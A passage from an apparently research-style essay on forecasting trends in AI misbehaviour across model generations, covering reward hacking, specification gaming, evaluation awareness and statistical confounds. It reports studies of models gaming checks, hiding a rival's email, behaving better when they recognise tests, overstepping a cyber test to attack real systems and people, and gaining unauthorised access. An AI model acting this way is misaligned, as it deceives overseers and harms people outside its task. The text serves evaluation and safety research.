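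*Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when the UK AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cyber tasks in July 2026, most would not admit to cheating when asked. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, concludes that models increasingly cheat on tests and that more capable models cheat in more sophisticated ways. Gray Swan's low rates for the newest models do not directly contradict this, since the tests and models differ, but they make it hard to argue that there is a single upward trend across the industry.

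### The same test on several pairs of models

A comparison is more informative if researchers give several developers' old and new models the same test. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) did this with 726 prompts designed to draw out harmful answers, some of which combined text with images. The prompts succeeded more often against GPT-5 than GPT-4o, and more often against Claude Sonnet 4.5 than Claude Sonnet 3.5. They succeeded somewhat less often against the newer Mistral and Alibaba models than against the older ones. One developer's results would therefore have been a poor guide to another's.

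The UK AI Security Institute's best-known figure for progress in safeguards compares only two models. Its experts needed about 40 times as much effort to get round the later model's protections against biological misuse as they did for the earlier model's. The difference is too large to dismiss as measurement error, but two models can't show how much safeguards vary between releases. Safeguards can also include filters that run outside the model, which a developer can add or remove without changing the model's propensities.

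Some tests don't allow even a simple comparison of two models. Evaluators often use *prefilling*, which means inserting text into a conversation as if the model had written it, to see whether the model will continue a harmful course of action. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) studied whether models notice prefilling in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*. They wrote 1,527 harmless questions about preferences, such as indie games or blockbusters, and for each model kept the questions it answered consistently. Eight of the 22 models had enough consistent answers to test. The researchers warn that the results are not directly comparable between models, because each model had a different set of questions.

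The results also depended heavily on how the researchers asked. Claude Opus 4.5 identified 9% to 35% of inserted passages that opposed its preferences, depending on where they appeared, and never flagged a passage it had written itself. With the most effective prompting, it identified 95% of the passages inserted into its reasoning. When the researchers inserted a record of seriously harmful actions, Opus 4.5 denied writing it in 88% of cases.

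On transcripts of ordinary programming tasks, Opus 4.5 was good at distinguishing its own work from other models'. Its successor, Opus 4.6, disowned nearly everything, including most of its own successful work. Evaluators who counted only how often each model disowned inserted text could have mistaken this change for better detection.

Anthropic's measurements of evaluation awareness show a steadier trend. Reviewers use tools that examine a model's internal activity to look for signs that it thinks it is being tested and that this affects a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports such signs in 32% of audit transcripts for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. If the first three models are treated as successive generations, a line through their log-odds predicts 38% for the fourth. This is only five points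 too low, but the 95% interval runs from 21% to 60%. Although the series is unusually smooth, its last increase was larger than the previous two combined.

The UK institute has also tracked how easily overseers can catch a misbehaving agent. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that let overseers do this are weakening, some faster than they expected.

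### Why a lower rate can come with a higher risk

The harm a model does depends on its propensity, on how many opportunities it gets and on how much damage each incident does:

expected harm = N × p × h,

where N is the number of situations in which the model could misbehave, p is its propensity and h is the average harm per incident. In Siren, misaligned use fell by a factor of between 16 and 43 from Mythos 5 to the newest models. If companies then gave agents ten times as many tasks, and each misuse did five times as much damage, expected harm would rise despite the fall.

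All three quantities can change with capability. A more capable agent gets longer tasks, more valuable credentials and less supervision, which increases N and h. It can also do more damage when it misbehaves. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview calls the model the company's best-aligned to date "by essentially all available measures", yet puts the overall risk from misalignment at "very low, but higher than for previous models". Anthropic compares the model to an experienced mountain guide, who may be more careful than a novice but takes clients on more dangerous climbs.

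The formula uses averages, which can be misleading when a few incidents account for most of the harm. A developer might eliminate thousands of minor boundary violations without affecting the rare behaviour that could cause a disaster. The measured rate would fall sharply, but the expected harm would hardly change. A forecaster should therefore estimate minor and severe incidents separately, even with far less data on the severe ones.

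Tests that find similar rates of misbehaviour can differ in how much harm it does. In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute asked Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with its cyber safeguards off and the internet deliberately available. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. That is 21% of runs, with a 95% interval of roughly 11% to 35% if the runs were independent. Mythos 5 had a similar rate of misaligned use in Siren, 25.8%, but Siren's weakened sandboxes sit inside a secure outer sandbox that protects real systems.

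Severe incidents outside deliberate tests are so rare that their rate depends mostly on what analysts count as an opportunity for one. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed the model could have got online. It found the fourth, involving an early version of Opus 4.6, in transcripts that this scan had missed. A later scan of about 481 million transcripts found the same four cases and no others as serious.

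The earlier scan implies one incident per 47,000 transcripts, and the later one implies one per 120 million. The second figure is less reassuring than it looks because its much larger total includes many kinds of transcript that Anthropic had no particular reason to think involved internet access. Neither figure can show a trend across model generations, because the four incidents are spread over several models, with at most a few for each.

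After these incidents, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment. In the system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it rated this risk low instead of very low, citing greater uncertainty. Yet Mythos 5.1's rate of misaligned use in Siren was about half that of Mythos 5.

### METR's review of the risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are very unlikely to have severe, undetected misalignment that affects their behaviour generally. One of four supporting claims is that experience with earlier Anthropic models makes such misalignment unlikely. The others concern experiments with deliberately bad training processes, the training of the models in question, and tests of their behaviour. One limitation the report lists is that capabilities and propensities might "change suddenly with scale".

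METR reviewed this part of the report in October 2026. Its best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment had indeed been low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

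If the risk from Anthropic's models is low because they can't yet do enough damage, as METR reasons, the trend in capability is more relevant than the falling rates in Siren. Those rates would be a reason to expect the risk to stay low if it were low because the models rarely misbehave. Capability has been rising faster than most published forecasts, so the risk could increase with the next generation even if every measured propensity stayed the same.

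## Changes in training and testing that imitate or hide a trend

It is hard to tell whether rising capability changes propensities, because developers change their training recipes at the same time. A forecaster who suspects that both matter could write

y = α + βc + γr,

where y is the log-odds of the behaviour, c is the model's capability, r is the amount of RL in its training, and β and γ are the effects of one more unit of each. Three releases supply three equations for the three unknowns α, β and γ. Unless capability and RL rose exactly in step, the equations have one solution, and it reproduces the three rates perfectly even if neither capability nor RL has any influence on the behaviour. The fit therefore tests neither effect.

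Suppose three successive releases show the behaviour at rates of 2%, 5% and 12%, capability rises by one unit per release, and the developer uses 0, 1 and 3 units of RL. The solution attributes almost the whole rise to capability, with a capability coefficient (β) of 0.94 and an RL coefficient (γ) close to zero. If the middle rate had been 4%, β would have been 0.24 and γ 0.47, so a unit of RL would have seemed to matter more than a unit of capability. If the middle rate had been 6%, RL would have seemed to reduce the behaviour.

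The difficulty is greater if RL and capability do rise in step. With 0, 1 and 2 units of RL, the rates determine only the sum β + γ, which is 0.95. Any way of splitting that sum fits equally well, including these two:

| Generation | Capability | RL | Measured rate | Capability raises the behaviour (β = 0.95, γ = 0) | RL raises it, capability lowers it (β = −0.50, γ = 1.45) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
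| 1 | 0 | 0 | 2% | −3.89 | −3.89 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 5% | −3.89 + 0.95 = −2.94 | −3.89 − 0.50 + 1.45 = −2.94 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 12% | −3.89 + 1.90 = −1.99 | −3.89 − 1.00 + 2.90 = −1.99 |
| 4 (forecast) | 3 | 2 | not yet known | −1.04, or 26% | −2.49, or 8% |

Statisticians call this an *identification problem*. More test runs would measure the combined effect of capability and RL more precisely but would not separate their contributions. This matters once the developer changes one without the other. If a fourth model had more capability but no additional RL, the rate would double under one explanation and fall by a third under the other.

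Testing the second model just before its RL stage could show whether capability or RL caused its higher rate. The rate would already be 5% if capability were responsible, but only about 1% if RL were, provided the RL stage added little capability.

### Experiments that change part of the recipe

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) makes this kind of before-and-after comparison with four pairs of open models. In each pair, the developer made the later model by training the earlier one further, mainly with RL on reasoning problems. The paper measures *specification gaming*, which means scoring well on a task in a way its designers did not intend, in eight settings. In one, a model has to complete several tasks, including summarising an article, but the file for that task is empty. An automatic check looks only for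 an answer in the right format, so the model can pass by inventing a summary. In another setting, an email assistant can hide a colleague's message recommending a better assistant.

Specification gaming rose in all four pairs, by between 32% and 170% of its starting rate. If RL made no difference and each pair was equally likely to go up or down, all four would rise about 6% of the time, so the count alone is only moderate evidence that RL increases gaming. The differences between settings add to that evidence, because gaming rose by an average of 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others, and coding problems were a large part of the models' RL training. The smallest rise was in a pair whose earlier model had already learned from reasoning written by two RL-trained models.

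Each pair shares the same pretraining, which removes one large confound. But RL also made the models more capable, and some of the earlier models made too little progress on the harder tasks to be able to cheat. The experiment therefore measures the total effect of the RL stage, which is γ plus β times the capability that RL added. That total is useful for predicting what a similar RL stage would do to another model, but it is a poor guide to the effect of a different RL stage. OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models cheated in fewer than 5% of runs on Gray Swan's tests, although developers routinely use RL to train such models.

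*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) found that even the direction of an effect can depend on what RL rewards. In *on-policy* RL, a model learns only from answers it has just produced. The researchers used it to train 11 small chat models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, in three simulated settings with three seeds each. Half the simulated users gave high ratings to answers that pleased them but would harm them later, such as encouragement to take up smoking. The researchers scored each model on how much more harmfully it treated these users than the rest.

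In a setting called Therapy Talk, where the model acts as a life coach, larger models became less exploitative. The rank correlation between size and exploitation was −0.84. With the same models and training method, it was +0.81 when a general-purpose chatbot gave similar advice and +0.72 when users asked about politics. Telling the general-purpose chatbot that it was a therapist alone removed the positive correlation. When the researchers also described the users' vulnerability openly and removed differences in writing style, the results came close to those in Therapy Talk.

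Eshuijs and colleagues then tested whether earlier safety training had protected the larger models. They gave two 7-billion-parameter base models the same RL training in Therapy Talk. Both became about as exploitative as the smallest chat models, while chat models of the same size showed little or no exploitation. This suggests that the protection came from training rather than size, although chat models differ from base models in more than safety training. They made this comparison only in Therapy Talk, so it does not show whether safety training would have helped or hurt in the settings where larger chat models did worse.

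A test before the RL stage would have given little warning. The Qwen models with 4, 7 and 14 billion parameters all initially treated the two groups of users alike, but the 4-billion model ended up more exploitative than the two smaller ones. If the effect of capability depends on the RL environment, the forecaster's equation also needs a term for their interaction. The equation then has four unknowns, one more than three releases can determine.

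Developers can also change when safety training happens. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 600 billion tokens from the same underlying sources. In three versions, they added harmful texts rewritten to explain the danger, along with examples of refusing harmful requests, starting at the beginning of pretraining, after 20% of it, or after 60%. A fourth version was trained only on safe text throughout.

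With ordinary text generation, the base models that got the safety material after 20% or 60% of pretraining were the safest, and the one trained only on safe text was the least safe. When the researchers used a generation method that discards continuations the model itself associates with harmful content, introducing the safety material at the start of pretraining worked best. The four versions' average scores on capability benchmarks ranged only from 35.6% to 37.2%, so a chart of safety against capability would not have helped explain why their safety differed.

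Starting later also meant seeing less safety material, so the experiment does not fully isolate timing. Sam and colleagues point out that more material did not consistently make the models safer, which suggests that timing matters too. Their error bars for attack rates reflect repeated sampling of answers, not repeated pretraining runs.

The order of post-training stages matters less in one experiment with agents. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, trained four open models on 72 simulated tasks with tools and tested them on another 72, using three different divisions of the tasks. A typical task asks the agent to free up disk space, which it can do safely only by checking which files are important. Separate scores recorded safety and helpfulness. Plaut trained some models for safety and then helpfulness, and calculated how much of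 the safety gain survived:

persistence = (safety after both stages − safety after helpfulness training only) / (safety after safety training only − safety after helpfulness training only).

On average, 84% survived. Earlier studies of chatbots generally found that further training easily wore away a model's refusals, so the result may depend on the kind of safety involved. Plaut also found that safer models were consistently less helpful, whatever the training order, with one score explaining 77% of the variation in the other. A developer that makes an agent less cautious in response to complaints could therefore raise the agent's rate of unsafe actions without making it more capable.

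### Practice for the test

Test results can also change because later models have had more practice on the test. *BAITBENCH* (2026) describes several ways information about a test can reach a model. Training and test examples can come from the same source, or the training data can include near-copies that a search for matching text misses. Developers can also use the same test repeatedly while building the model, much as Anthropic uses Siren to decide what to fix.

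Models can gain an advantage on a benchmark without seeing any of its questions if developers train them on the kind of task it uses, such as multiple-choice questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, regard this practice as legitimate, or at least unavoidable, but it makes comparisons between models misleading. They compared 56 base models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems. After allowing for pretraining compute, they found that models trained after November 2023 scored much higher than older ones.

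The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same data before testing it. They used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The newer models' advantage almost disappeared. As a check, the researchers fine-tuned one copy of each older model and left the other copy unchanged. This produced gaps like those between old and new models, and fine-tuning both copies equally removed them.

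| Comparison | Gap on MMLU, in points | Gap on GSM8K, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Newer models minus older models | 7.3 | 19.1 |
| The same, after equal practice | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Older models with practice minus the same models without | 8.6 | 22.3 |
| The same, after equal practice | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Changing the test format was enough to create a trend. On two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, a model's answer is normally the option whose text it assigns the highest probability. Newer models had no significant advantage under this scoring, but they had a large one when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues rewrote the same questions as multiple-choice tests in the style of MMLU. The newer models had probably become better at the multiple-choice format, since memorised answers should have helped in both versions.

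*Deep Ignorance* (2025) used equal practice with the test format to check a safety result. The researchers filtered dangerous biology out of a model's pretraining data, and the model scored poorly on a multiple-choice test of that knowledge. The filter might also have removed practice with multiple-choice questions, which could have lowered the score. Extra practice made little difference, so the researchers concluded that the model lacked the knowledge.

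The method is less reliable for reasoning. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) explains that the same base model can perform quite differently depending on which reasoning dataset researchers use for practice, and proposes RL-based practice that needs no separate training set.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, used thousands of open models to estimate the best score that developers could reach with a given amount of pretraining compute. On four of six benchmarks, estimates from one period held up well for models from the next. In mathematics, the score attainable with the same compute kept rising. A separate check of frontier models found no clear sign that leaked questions had inflated scores on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition. But the researchers did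 not equalise how much models had practised mathematics problems, so more practice could explain part of the rise. Whatever the cause, a forecaster who relied on compute alone would have missed it.

Fine-tuning every model on a propensity test to give them equal practice would change the propensity itself, such as how often the models deceive. Evaluators can instead give the models equal practice with the test's tools and answer format on harmless tasks, then test them on scenarios written after the newest model finished training.

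### Changed graders, prompts and tools

Evaluators often use one AI model to grade another, and may upgrade the grader between releases. If 2% of runs contain misbehaviour, a grader that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless runs will report a rate of 2.8%. A replacement that catches the same share but wrongly flags 4% of the harmless runs will report 5.7%, about double, although the tested model hasn't changed. False alarms make up more of the reported rate when the behaviour is rarer.

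Eshuijs and colleagues checked their AI grader against three people who scored 150 responses. The grader ranked the responses about as consistently as the people did, but it scored the advice as less harmful on average. The researchers could therefore use it to tell whether exploitation rose during training. If they had used human graders for one generation and the AI grader for the next, the newer generation could have seemed less harmful only because its grader was more lenient.

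Prompts can also have large effects, which vary between models. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told models that they could skip an impossible task or stop without submitting an answer. Across the three settings where this applied, specification gaming fell sharply in the models from OpenAI and xAI, but stayed the same or rose slightly in the others. In the task with the empty file, the rate fell to 7% for xAI's Grok and below 3% for every other model. A forecaster therefore can't correct for a prompt change like this by subtracting the same amount from every model's score.

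The amount of reasoning a test allows also affects how often models game tasks. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found more gaming at high reasoning effort than at low effort in all six models they tested, although the error bars overlapped for three of them. But the two Claude models gamed tasks at least as often with reasoning switched off as at any other setting. If evaluators test each new model at its maximum effort, and that maximum increases with every release, some of the apparent trend may come from the increase in effort.

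### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is harder to remove than a changed prompt, because it depends on both the model and the test. If a model recognises a test in a share a of runs, the measured rate is

m = a × pₜ + (1 − a) × pᵤ,

where pₜ is the rate of misbehaviour when the model recognises the test and pᵤ the rate when it doesn't. Suppose pₜ is 1% and pᵤ is 10% in three successive generations, but recognition rises from 20% to 50% and then 90%. The measured rate falls from 8.2% to 5.5% and then 1.9%. An evaluator would see steady progress, although each model would misbehave in 10% of cases when it did not suspect a test.

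Anthropic tried to measure this effect in Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that the model's internal representations of concepts such as "fake or suspicious content" grew stronger during training. They were also active when researchers gave the model emails designed to tempt it into blackmail. The researchers suppressed these representations with *activation steering*, which adds or subtracts a pattern in a model's internal activity while it runs. The model then mentioned being tested much less often, and in some cases it misbehaved more. In one set of tests, the rate of misbehavior rose from 0% to roughly 8%.

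Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* reports the effects of this intervention in scenarios built to tempt the model and in longer audit conversations. The results are good evidence that awareness had hidden some misbehaviour, but the rate in real use may not be 8%, because steering can disturb a model in other ways. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) found that some combinations of steering strength and location made one model return empty answers.

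Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, an outside organisation that also tested Sonnet 4.5, could not rule out that awareness of being tested partly explained the model's low rates of deception. Mowshowitz argued in *Claude Sonnet 4.5* that awareness was not the main explanation, because the model also improved where it could not tell a test from ordinary use. These views are compatible, since later training may have reduced misbehaviour while awareness made the reduction look larger than it was.

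Schoen and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, found that further training cut covert rule-breaking by OpenAI's o3 from 13% of test runs to 0.4%, but the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be in a test. The researchers edited that reasoning and let the models continue from there. Models covertly broke rules less often when the edited reasoning treated the situation as a test, and more often when it treated the situation as real. The researchers therefore could not rule out that awareness of being tested explained part of the improvement.

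Such counterfactual tests may underestimate the effect of awareness. *Thought Branches* (2025) compared different ways of changing a model's reasoning in scenarios about blackmail and whistleblowing. Sentences that the researchers wrote or took from elsewhere had effects close to zero, and models often ignored them. Alternative sentences that the model generated itself had larger effects. A small change in behavior after a handwritten edit is therefore weak evidence that awareness doesn't matter.

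Training data can teach a model to behave differently in tests. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed*, Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a model on invented documents that described it as adding type hints, a kind of optional label, to its code during evaluations but not in ordinary use. After further training to reinforce the habit, the model used type hints more often when there were signs of an evaluation. Steering could make it go back to behaving as it did in ordinary use. The researchers created this harmless habit deliberately, but public papers about AI tests can also enter the training data of later models. A new generation's training data may therefore include more information about an old test than was available to the generation for which researchers designed it.

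By late 2026, models suspected they were being tested in nearly every case in some evaluations. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Considering the possibility is weaker than believing it, so 96% is probably an overestimate of *a* in the formula. But if *a* were that high, a measured misbehaviour rate of 1% could mean a rate as high as 25% when the model suspected nothing, because all the misbehaviour could have occurred in those 4% of cases.

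Measured rates can also rise when a model believes it is in a simulation, because it may do things it would avoid if it thought real people were involved. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied the incident in which Mythos 5 attacked real people during the UK institute's cyber test. In simulated repeats, the model often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. The researchers recommend counting such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model reasons that the setting is simulated.

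The direction of the bias is therefore uncertain, and it may differ between generations. Newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5 in follow-up tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the UK institute disagree about whether better training or awareness of being evaluated explains the improvement. The forecast depends on which explanation is right, because better training should also reduce misbehaviour in real use, while awareness might reduce it only in tests.

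Counting how often models say they are being tested does not solve the problem. Heidari and colleagues found internal signals that distinguished test prompts from ordinary ones in all six open models they studied. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to an honesty test showed no sign of awareness, and the strength of the internal signal barely predicted which answers showed it. These models were much smaller than the leading ones, so the percentages may not apply to larger models. The mismatch is still a reason not to correct a trend simply by excluding runs in which the model mentions a test. Those runs may also involve the most tempting scenarios, in which case excluding them would distort the remaining sample.

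Sometimes a trend can't be extended to a new model because the model recognises the tests. Anthropic had published results for earlier models on tests of blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for a crime, but it did not report full results for Claude Haiku 4.5. The model showed clear signs of recognising all three scenarios, and the company did not trust the results to reflect real behaviour. Withholding misleading results was reasonable, but it left no figure to compare with those for earlier models.

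### Retesting and disclosure

The simplest remedy for a changed test is to keep old models available and run them on the new version. Suppose an old model misbehaved in 4% of runs on the old test, and a new model misbehaves in 9% on the revised one. If the old model misbehaves in 8% of runs on the revised test, most of the apparent rise came from the revision. Running the new model on the old test as well would show whether the revision affects both models equally. Correcting for other confounds requires information that developers rarely publish.

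| Possible confound | How to check it | What outsiders usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| New RL stage | Test the same model just before and after the stage | Unreleased checkpoints and the tasks RL rewarded |
| New timing or order of safety training | Repeat the training from the same starting point with the old schedule | Training schedules and intermediate models |
| Practice for the test | Use new scenarios and equal practice with the format | Training data and how often the developer consulted the test |
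| New grader | Regrade old and new transcripts with the same grader | Full transcripts |
| New prompt, tools or reasoning effort | Run old and new models under both sets of conditions | Exact test settings, and models the developer has withdrawn |
| Evaluation awareness | Suppress awareness in each generation and compare tests with real use | Internal activity and records of private use |

Full written reasoning would help with several of these checks, but most leading developers provide only summaries or nothing. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also lacked access to the developers' RL tasks and training attempts, so they could not tell how much of the gaming came from cheating that RL had rewarded and how much from the general style of reasoning that RL teaches. The difference affects the forecast because a developer could fix the tasks that rewarded cheating, but might have to change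 its whole approach to RL if the style of reasoning is the cause.

Anthropic discloses more about evaluation awareness than most of its outside critics could measure. It reported that Claude Sonnet 5's outputs mentioned being tested much more often than those of earlier models, but that it had seen only modest effects on behaviour so far. For Mythos 5.2, it published the share of audit transcripts in which awareness appeared to influence a choice. cheema objects that the company gave little or no estimate of whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that estimate for each generation, readers can't adjust the trend for evaluation awareness.

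## Comparing models of different sizes within a family

Successive releases usually differ in capability and training recipe, but models in the same family differ mainly in size. If a behaviour becomes steadily more common from the smallest model to the largest, size is the most likely cause. Many families are free to download, so outsiders can repeat the comparison and examine the models' internal activity.

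Developers rarely train every model in a family in exactly the same way. Pythia, a family built for research, comes close, with models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters all trained on 300 billion tokens. In Alibaba's Qwen1.5 family, the models up to 4 billion parameters trained on 2.4 trillion tokens, those from 7 to 32 billion on 4 trillion, and the 72-billion model on 3 trillion. Training compute is roughly six times the product of parameters and tokens, so the 72-billion model is 2.25 times the size of the 32-billion model but used only about 1.7 times the compute.

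Most families also have only three to five sizes, about as many data points as a developer's recent releases provide, so a line fitted to them is just as uncertain.

### Observational scaling laws

Ruan and colleagues got round the shortage by combining families. Their method for predicting capabilities from public models has three steps.

"Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance" (Ruan et al., 2024) uses the scores of 77 base models from 21 families on standard tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming and truthfulness. It reduces these scores to three measures with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combinations of scores that best capture the differences between models. The first measure reflects general ability, the second emphasises mathematics and coding, and the third mainly reflects programming. Together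 they account for about 97% of the variation in scores.

They then related each measure, S, to training compute, C, separately for each family:

S = θ log C + ν.

The line's slope θ describes how efficiently a family turns compute into capability, and ν is the family's starting level. For general ability, the line explained more than 90% of the variation within each family whose models were trained with comparable recipes.

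Finally, they related the capability measures to the outcome they wanted to predict, using the same coefficients for every family:

log-odds of success = βS + α.

With three measures, βS is a weighted sum, but suppose for simplicity that there is only one measure and that each extra unit adds 2 to the log-odds of success. If ten times more compute adds one unit of capability in one family and half a unit in another, it multiplies the odds of success by 7.4 in the first family and 2.7 in the second. But two models with equal capability should have equal odds of success, whichever family they come from. This assumption lets us use weak models from many families to predict how a strong model from another family will perform.

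In their main tests, Ruan and colleagues fitted the curves to the 47 models with the least training compute, then predicted the other 30. Capability measures gave better predictions than compute or size. These measures also predicted how much the stronger models would gain on mathematics problems from reasoning step by step. Twelve well-chosen models gave nearly the same curves as all 47, while randomly chosen ones did much worse.

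The researchers published their formulas in May 2024 and tested them four months later on 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B. The forecasts held up well on tasks where abilities had once seemed to emerge suddenly. They were somewhat off for mathematics problems answered without step-by-step reasoning, but still better than forecasts based on compute.

### Attainable scores at a fixed size

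An accurate relationship between size and performance can be out of date a year later. Zhang and colleagues found that attainable mathematics scores kept rising at the same compute, and they also estimated the change at a fixed size. They counted a score as attainable if only about 2% of fine-tuned models exceeded it. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the attainable score on a set of hard mathematics problems rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, it rose from 15% to 52%. A curve fitted across sizes at the start would have missed all of this progress, because size did not change.

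Fine-tuning can also produce large differences between models of the same size. One model built on Llama 3.2 1B scored 48% on the hard mathematics problems, while the next best model with the same base scored 8%. Zhang and colleagues did not establish why, but such outliers can come from training on the benchmark. They add that a new kind of training recipe could raise attainable scores at every level of compute. Forecasters would notice only after the change, when more new models than expected scored above the old curve.

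### Propensities that rise in one family and fall in another

Ruan and colleagues predicted capabilities, which mostly improve with scale. One of their input benchmarks, TruthfulQA, is closer to a propensity because it tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. In their data, Pythia's score fell from 47.5% at 70 million parameters to 33.0% at 12 billion, while Qwen1.5's rose from 38.3% at 0.5 billion to 59.6% at 72 billion. A forecaster with only Pythia's scores would have expected larger models to keep getting less truthful. The Pythia models are weaker on most tests, so truthfulness might fall and then recover as capability grows, but a straight line couldn't represent that.

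Agents under pressure to meet a target show a similar split. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compared a smaller and a larger model in each of two families and found opposite effects of size. In one scenario, an agent had to grade students under a fixed policy while meeting a pass rate of 85%. The smaller of OpenAI's gpt-oss models behaved safely and the larger one did not. The study suggests that greater capability can help a model find a way to hit the target or recognize reasons not to, depending on which consideration dominates its plan.

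*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) reviewed earlier comparisons and found that the effect of size varied by behaviour. Larger models tended to be more sycophantic but better at judging their own confidence, and one study found no link between size and resistance to jailbreaks within families. Most of the comparisons used two to five sizes from one family.

Canale then measured how much training it takes to correct a behaviour, using one recipe on Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The model is a power law,

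B = aN^α,

where N is the number of parameters and B is the compute needed to bring the behaviour below a fixed rate. For false answers α was −0.05, so a model ten times as large needed about 10% less compute. For risky stated dispositions it was 0.48, which means three times as much. The estimate for sycophancy was 0.89, or nearly eight times as much, but it was too uncertain to show whether the cost grows more slowly than the model. Canale also planted a hidden trigger for bad behaviour. Training removed it quickly when the trigger was known, but safety training without that knowledge failed at four of five sizes.

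Small models can give a misleading picture of the total cost of correcting behaviours, even if the cost for each behaviour follows an exact power law. Suppose correcting one behaviour costs 100 × N^0.5 and correcting another costs N^1.5, with N in billions of parameters. The slope of the combined cost on a log-log chart is the average of the two exponents, weighted by cost. It rises from 0.51 at 1 billion parameters to 1.0 at 100 billion and 1.4 at 1 trillion, as the faster-growing cost goes from 1% of the total to 91%. Canale proves that the log-log slope of any sum of rising power-law costs increases with model size unless all the exponents are equal.

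### A power law for evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is the best test of how far a family comparison can be trusted, because several groups have measured it at many sizes.

Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, reported results for 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. They used a *linear probe*, which detects a simple pattern in a model's internal activity. To find the pattern at each layer of the network, they took 203 examples contrasting tests with ordinary use and subtracted the average activity for one kind from the average for the other. They then scored 400 new prompts by how strongly each produced the pattern.

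These scores are usually summarised by the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen prompt of one kind scores higher than a randomly chosen prompt of the other. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Chaudhary and colleagues took the layer whose AUROC was furthest from 0.5 in each model and found that this distance grew with model size. They described the relationship as a power law and proposed using it to forecast deceptive behaviour in larger models.

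The evidence is weaker than that suggests. The paper shows a smoothed trend line but gives no exponent or measure of fit. It reports 15 models from four families in its main analysis but names only ten: five from Gemma 3, two each from Phi-3 and Llama 3.1, and one from GPT-OSS. Only Gemma 3 has enough sizes to show the shape of a trend within a family, and its largest model was an outlier. Even an exact law for test recognition would not forecast deception, because recognising a test is different from deceiving anyone.

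The researchers also left out Alibaba's Qwen models, citing unusual patterns and reports that Qwen's training data included some benchmarks. An appendix shows that awareness did not increase with size in Qwen. Excluding a family that contradicts the trend makes the trend look more consistent across families than it is.

### Denser sampling

In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) used the same kind of probe and the same 400 prompts on 11 models, including six sizes of Qwen 2.5. Manek also asked each model directly whether a prompt came from a test or from real use, a question that guessing would get right 50% of the time.

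| Model | Best probe score (AUROC) | Accuracy when asked |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.711 | 56% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.791 | 49% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.792 | 48% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.690 | 59% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.754 | 62% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.730 | 59% |
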